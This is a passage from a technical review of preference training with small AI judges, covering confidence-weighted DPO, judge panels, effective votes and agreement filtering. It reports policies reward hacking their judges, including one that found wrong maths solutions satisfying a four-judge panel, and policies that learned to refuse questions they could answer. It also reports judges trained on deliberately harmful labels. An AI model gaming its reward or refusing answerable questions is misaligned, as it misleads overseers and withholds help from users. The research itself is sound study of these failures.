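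### Weighting pairs by confidence

Afzali and colleagues proposed confidence-weighted preference optimization, in which a pair counts for more when the judge is surer of its label. Their judges, OPT-125M and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, learned from human labels on 30% of a dataset with the usual loss for a reward model. The judge then labelled the other 70% of the pairs, and the policy trained on those. If the judge's two scores differ by $\delta$, the pair gets the weight

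$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\delta) - 0.5\big)$$

A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05, so the first pair counts about nine times as much as the second. Training multiplies the policy's loss on each pair by this weight. The loss can come from DPO or a related method.

At the start of DPO, the weight has the same effect as the soft labels that Lee and colleagues used. A judge with a gap of 1 gives its choice a 73% probability, so its soft label would be 73/27, and either method updates the policy 46% as strongly as a definite label would. Later in training, a soft label stops changing the policy once the policy's implied probability matches the judge's, whereas a weighted label keeps pushing in the same direction, though more and more weakly. This formula did best of the four that Afzali and colleagues tried, but they didn't compare any of them with soft labels.

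### Results against human labels

Afzali and colleagues trained OPT 13B and Qwen 2.5 14B on three datasets with three losses: DPO, IPO and robust DPO. Their main measure was how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the fine-tuned starting model. This win rate averaged 69.1% with weighted labels, 65.8% with human labels on the same pairs and 65.7% with unweighted labels from a small judge. Weighted labels did best in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but with plain DPO their lead over unweighted labels was only 2.4 points for OPT and 0.8 for Qwen. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on weighted labels also led those trained on human labels by about four points.

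The next table shows gold win rates for Qwen policies of different sizes, all trained with plain DPO and the half-billion-parameter judge.

| Policy | Chat, human labels | Chat, unweighted | Chat, weighted | Summaries, human labels | Summaries, unweighted | Summaries, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.4 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 60.3 |
| 3B | 66.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
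| 7B | 71.1 | 72.0 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| 14B | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |

As Qwen policies get larger, the lead of weighted labels over human ones shrinks from 9.9 points to 1.8 on chat and from 8.5 to 1.8 on summaries. OPT policies show the same trend on summaries but not on chat. Afzali and colleagues suggest that larger policies gain less because a strong starting model leaves less room for improvement. That explanation doesn't fit the Qwen results well, because human labels improved larger policies more. Larger policies may instead be better at averaging out wrong labels, which would leave less for the weights to correct. A 14-billion-parameter policy is small by current standards, and the trend gives little reason to expect much benefit for a far larger one.

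Afzali and colleagues also report that the weighted method, using human labels on 30% of the data only to train the judge, beat DPO trained on human labels for all of the data in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was OPT 1.3B on HH-RLHF, where DPO on human labels won by 71.9% to 69.9%. In a test with human labels on 20% of the data, the weighted method won by 70.3% to 69.7%. After the researchers filtered HH-RLHF by length, 30% of it was about 21,000 pairs, so training the judge still takes a fair amount of human labeling.

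The 20% claim is based on a difference of 0.6 points between single training runs. When Afzali and colleagues split the test prompts for their main results into three parts, the standard deviation of scores across the parts was typically two to four points. That implies an error of one or two points in a full score, not counting variation between training runs.

### Weights, filters and better judges

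The weighted and unweighted labels also came from different judges. The unweighted labels came from a judge trained with DPO, as in Tao and Li's work, while the weighted ones came from a reward model. Afzali and colleagues found that the reward model agreed with people more often, so a better judge could account for much of the weighted labels' lead.

They also trained policies on the reward model's labels without weights, using either all the pairs or only those the judge was most confident about. The table compares these runs with the weighted ones on HH-RLHF.

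| Set of runs | Labels | OPT 1.3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | 64.4 | 61.8 |
| First | Judge, all pairs | 65.9 | 63.2 |
| First | Judge, surest 30% of pairs | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| Second | Human | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Second | Judge, weighted | 69.9 | 75.2 |

Measured against human labels from the same set of runs, keeping the surest 30% did better than weighting. It scored 3.3 and 9.5 points above human labels, while weighting scored 1.6 points below and 4.1 above. Afzali and colleagues conclude that weighting works better, because its scores of 69.9 and 75.2 are higher than the 67.7 and 71.3 from keeping the surest 30%. But human labels also scored seven to nine points higher in the runs that tested weighting, which suggests that the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

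The results within the first set are more convincing. In all six comparisons, covering two policies and three versions of the dataset, training on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence beat training on every label, by an average of 3.3 points for OPT and 6.1 for Qwen. Gao and colleagues had found a similar benefit using confidence from the gold reward model itself, whereas here the confidence came from the small judge, as it would in practice. Weights do have the practical advantage that the developer needn't choose a cutoff, and 30% wasn't always the best one. For Qwen on the helpfulness data, keeping 40% worked better.

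In every comparison with human labels, the two policies' gold win rates may also not be directly comparable. Before preference training, one policy learned to imitate the answers that people preferred, and the other learned to imitate the answers that the judge chose. If the gold win rate compares each policy with its own starting model, the two rates have different baselines.

The gold reward models' scores are also a questionable measure of quality. Afzali and colleagues show two summaries of a Reddit post of about 60 words. The starting model's summary has about 40 words and covers the main points. The policy trained with weights wrote a summary slightly longer than the post, which they present as an improvement. Another example follows the same pattern as the vegetable question. Asked how to keep a nature journal, the starting model asked what kind of journal the user wanted and scored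 −7.9, while the trained policy gave direct advice and scored 15.4.

### A judge that barely agreed with people

Afzali and colleagues also retested the kind of judge Tao and Li used, which scores an answer by how much DPO training has raised its probability. On HH-RLHF, this judge agreed with human labels on 52.1% of pairs when it used OPT-125M and 52.6% when it used Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Reward models of the same sizes reached 63.8% and 63.2%, and took half as long to train.

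Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on labels from a judge that agrees with people 52% of the time, barely better than chance, beat its starting point on 81.4% of chat prompts, against 78.8% with human labels. Averaged over the four OPT policies on chat, the figures were 61.2% with the judge's labels and 59.9% with human labels. If the judge's errors were random, then under the theory of flipped labels, small margins would shrink to about 4% of their true size and training would achieve very little.

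One possible explanation is that DPO makes some changes with almost any labels, such as answering more directly, and that these changes raise the gold win rate. Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments, in which random labels nearly matched informative ones, are consistent with this. If so, many of the reported gains are weak evidence of label quality. However, the choice of labels did affect the win rate on summaries. OPT policies trained on the unweighted judge's labels averaged 50.0%, no better than their starting point, while human labels gave 55.2%.

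The 52% figure may also be wrong. Tao and Li had measured 60.6% for OPT-125M. In one passage, Afzali and colleagues describe the judge as picking whichever answer has the higher probability, without comparing it with the probability before training. That rule favours short answers and could easily score close to chance. An appendix gives the correct formula. If they used it to label the training data and used the simpler rule only to measure agreement, the labels' actual agreement was higher than 52% and there is little left to explain. Training one more policy on random labels would show how much the outcome measure depends on the labels.

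### Sure and wrong

Confidence measures how far apart the judge's two scores are, not whether the judge is right. Random mistakes mostly happen when the scores are close, so the weights reduce their effect, but many of these mistakes are on responses of similar quality and do little harm anyway. A consistent bias creates a wide gap between the scores by itself, so the weights don't reduce its effect.

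Suppose a judge adds 2 to the score of any answer with a list. If two answers are equally good but only one has a list, their scores differ by 2 and the pair gets a weight of 0.76. If neither answer has a list and one is better by 0.5, the pair gets a weight of 0.24. The biased label from the first pair therefore counts about three times as much as the sound label from the second, whereas the two would count equally without weights.

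A tiny model can be extremely confident about a meaningless difference, as some of the published examples show. In one, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and neither reply addresses the question. The judge chose "You can download it from your browser", against the human label, with a weight of 0.9999, which corresponds to a gap of about 10 between the two replies' scores. These examples count against the argument by Afzali and colleagues that pairs with such high confidence are clear cases that deserve heavy weights.

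Confidence weights reduced the effect of bad training data in a judge but could not remove it. As the share of deliberately harmful labels in the judge's training set rose from 5% to 20%, the gold win rate on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weights and from 70.1% to 62.2% with the unweighted method. The weights did not prevent the whole drop because the judge had learned the harmful preference and often gave it high confidence.

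The clearest failure came in online training, where a half-billion-parameter judge labelled new answers from Qwen 2.5 3B throughout DPO. On chat, the gold win rate was 55.1% with the weighted method and 56.3% with the unweighted one. On summaries, both policies ended worse than they started. The weighted method had scored higher on both tasks offline. Afzali and colleagues attribute the difference to the new answers, because the judge had trained only on answers from the old dataset. Its confidence was evidently not a useful sign that the new answers were unfamiliar.

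The same policy reached 85.3% on chat and 66.9% on summaries when a different reward model, also with half a billion parameters, supplied the online labels, so size alone can't explain this failure. What a small judge has learned can matter far more than its size, at least by this measure and in a short run.

### The arithmetic of voting

If three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

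$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Five such judges would reach 83.7% and nine would reach 90.1%. If the three judges share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, the majority is right $0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 78.4\% = 74.2\%$ of the time. If they always share a verdict, it is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge.

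Weak judges can also make a panel less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right on only 74.4% of pairs, even when their mistakes are unrelated.

A standard formula from survey statistics turns the overlap between judges' mistakes into a number of effective votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, then

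$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The three judges that share a verdict half the time have a correlation of 0.5, so they are worth 1.5 votes. However many judges a developer adds, the panel can't be worth more than $1/\bar\phi$ votes.

### Panels as evaluators

Most studies test panels for evaluating finished models, not for training new ones. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. The panel was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, each from a different developer, and it cost a seventh to an eighth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo. On three sets of factual questions, the judges checked whether an answer contained the reference answer. The table shows how well they agreed with people, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). The last column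 shows how well each judge's ranking of chat models correlated with a public ranking based on human votes.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chat ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

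The panel beat GPT-4 in every test, but on factual questions it was barely ahead of its best member, and on HotpotQA it was slightly behind that member. Much of GPT-4's poor result came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink the task, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The factual tests also involved matching an answer to a reference, which is much easier than choosing the better of two essays. The chat ranking is closer to preference labelling, and the panel's advantage was larger there. Pooling also reduced the effect of each judge's preference for models from its own family.

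The later paper *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlap, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three of the four tests, the judges decided how two statements were related or which explanation fitted a story, and their answers were compared with the majority of 100 human answers. On the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two chat answers. "If independent" is the accuracy of a simulated panel whose judges have the same error rates but make unrelated mistakes.

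| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent judges, and on MNLI five of them would have reached 90% of that number. Letting the judges reason before answering made their mistakes more alike. Kohli also tried giving more accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical mistakes, but no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

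Choosing judges from different developers helped only a little. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

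The comparison with the best single judge slightly understates the value of panels, because a developer usually doesn't know which judge is best without collecting human labels. On MNLI the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, so voting is still a sensible precaution against picking a poor judge.

Enlarging the panel further changes little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same three language tasks. The 32 judges matched the spread of human answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would, and a larger panel of similar models would hardly do better.

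The choice of members mattered more. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, Li and colleagues replaced at most two. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and those they added ranked 15th or lower. A weaker judge can therefore improve a panel if it makes different mistakes from the others, which is some reason to include small judges.

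Human labels can also show how to combine the votes. A developer could build a full table of how often people agree with each possible combination of verdicts. Seven judges who each answer yes or no can produce 128 combinations, and seven who score from 1 to 5 can produce 78,125, so most combinations will have few labels or none. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) reports that simpler methods, such as a calibrated average, had lower error than a full table in 16 of 20 tests, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The full table did better in simulated data with plentiful labels, where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts. With few human labels, a small panel and a simple average are usually the better choice.

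### Policies trained with several judges

Far fewer experiments train a policy on a panel's judgments. In an early example, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) combined the scores of several reward models during reinforcement learning. Ensembles reduced reward hacking compared with a single reward model. They worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed, presumably because separately pretrained models have less in common. Some forms of reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining, because every member made the same kind of error.

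*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) repeated the test with prompted language models. The policy, Qwen 3 4B, solved grade-school mathematics problems, and four models judged each solution: the policy itself, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral NeMo. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the word "Yes", so strong doubt from one judge lowers the reward sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29.

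The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the panel's reward kept rising. The policy could get a high reward only by satisfying all four judges, so it had evidently found wrong solutions that satisfied them all. These may have been fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, like those that Wang's judges misjudged.

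Judges can also share the same unjustified doubts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge doubted that kind of answer. Replacing the judge with a jury did not remove the refusals. Rewarding the policy for agreeing with its other answers worked as well as using an answer key and didn't teach it to refuse. This is surprising evidence for self-judging, though it applies to questions with definite answers.

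A panel can also set the strength of training on each pair without changing any labels. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, had Qwen-Max, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash read about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each judge rated the size of the difference between the answers and its confidence that the existing label was right, both from 0 to 1. The product of the two ratings set the pair's own value of $\beta$ in the DPO loss:

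$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

A size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 give 0.22. Three judges each used three prompts, and the final value combined all nine results. The table compares length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval with those from random values of $\beta_i$ and from the best of three fixed values.

| Policy | Before DPO | Random $\beta_i$ | Panel's $\beta_i$ | Best fixed $\beta$ |
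|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 41.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.80 |

The panel's values beat random ones by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so they probably contained useful information. But they didn't beat ordinary DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$. The panel's main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to try several values of $\beta$. He and colleagues found single-judge versions that beat ordinary DPO on two policies, but they picked the best of many versions by their scores on the same benchmark.

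The formula may be part of the problem. A pair with $\beta_i = 0.3$ initially affects the model ten times as strongly as a pair with 0.03, as intended, but its effect also fades sooner. Once training has changed the ratio between the two answers' probabilities in each pair by a factor of about $e^{10}$, the doubtful pair, with the lower $\beta_i$, has the stronger effect. A confidence weight avoids this side effect because it multiplies the whole loss.

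These three judges were probably much larger than the policies, so the experiment did not directly test small judges. In a related experiment, *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of 227 human annotators during DPO, which raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B from 36.7% to 41.1%. Such estimates rely partly on annotators making different mistakes, and model judges are more likely than humans to make the same ones.

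### Filtering by agreement

A developer can discard the pairs on which judges disagree instead of settling the disagreements by vote. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) keeps a pair of grammar corrections only if the judges are unanimous. People compared 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. They reached a consensus on 31 of the kept pairs, and the judges matched it on 24 (77%). They reached a consensus on 19 of the discarded pairs, and the judges matched it on 11 (58%). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that the filter selects pairs on which people also agree with one another, which probably differ more clearly in quality.

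Unanimous judges can still be wrong, however. In Kohli's test on MNLI, the nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. That is much lower than their overall error rate of 28%, but independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02%. Because the judges share the remaining errors, those errors are more likely to push a policy consistently in one direction. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that when several judges decide which examples to keep, the resulting data depend on how much the judges' errors overlap as well as on each judge's accuracy.

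Adding judges can also change few labels when the judges already agree. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to build preference pairs, then repeated the process with annotations from three other models. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. A vote among the four judges would have produced mostly the same labels, though their agreement doesn't show that the labels were right.

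The version of this filter that takes the least compute runs one judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and keeps the pair only if the judge picks the same answer both times. If the judge is right 70% of the time in each order and its mistakes in one order are independent of its mistakes in the other, it is right both times on 49% of pairs and wrong both times on 9%. The filter then keeps 58% of the pairs, and 84% of their labels are right. But if the judge's mistakes come from a bias toward lists, it will repeat them in both orders. The filter will then keep every pair, and accuracy will stay at 70%.

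How much data this filter removes depends heavily on the judge. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the order of the answers reversed 42% of the Qwen judge's verdicts, 47% of Llama's, 53% of Yi's and 79% of Gemma's. A judge that made independent random mistakes would pick a given answer with probability $p$ each time and reverse its verdict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above 0.5. Gemma's verdicts must therefore have depended on the order of the answers. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time would also reverse 79% of its verdicts.

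Filtering by order also made the judges' preference for their own family more visible. It averaged 21.1 percentage points among the pairs that passed, compared with 6.7 when Awuni and colleagues counted reversed pairs as ties. Removing the ties alone would raise the average to about 15. The rest of the increase comes from a change in the mix of pairs and judges, since Qwen's verdicts passed far more often than Gemma's. A policy trained only on the consistent pairs would learn from fewer labels distorted by position, but the remaining labels would carry more family preference on average. Awuni and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it isn't known which effect would matter more.
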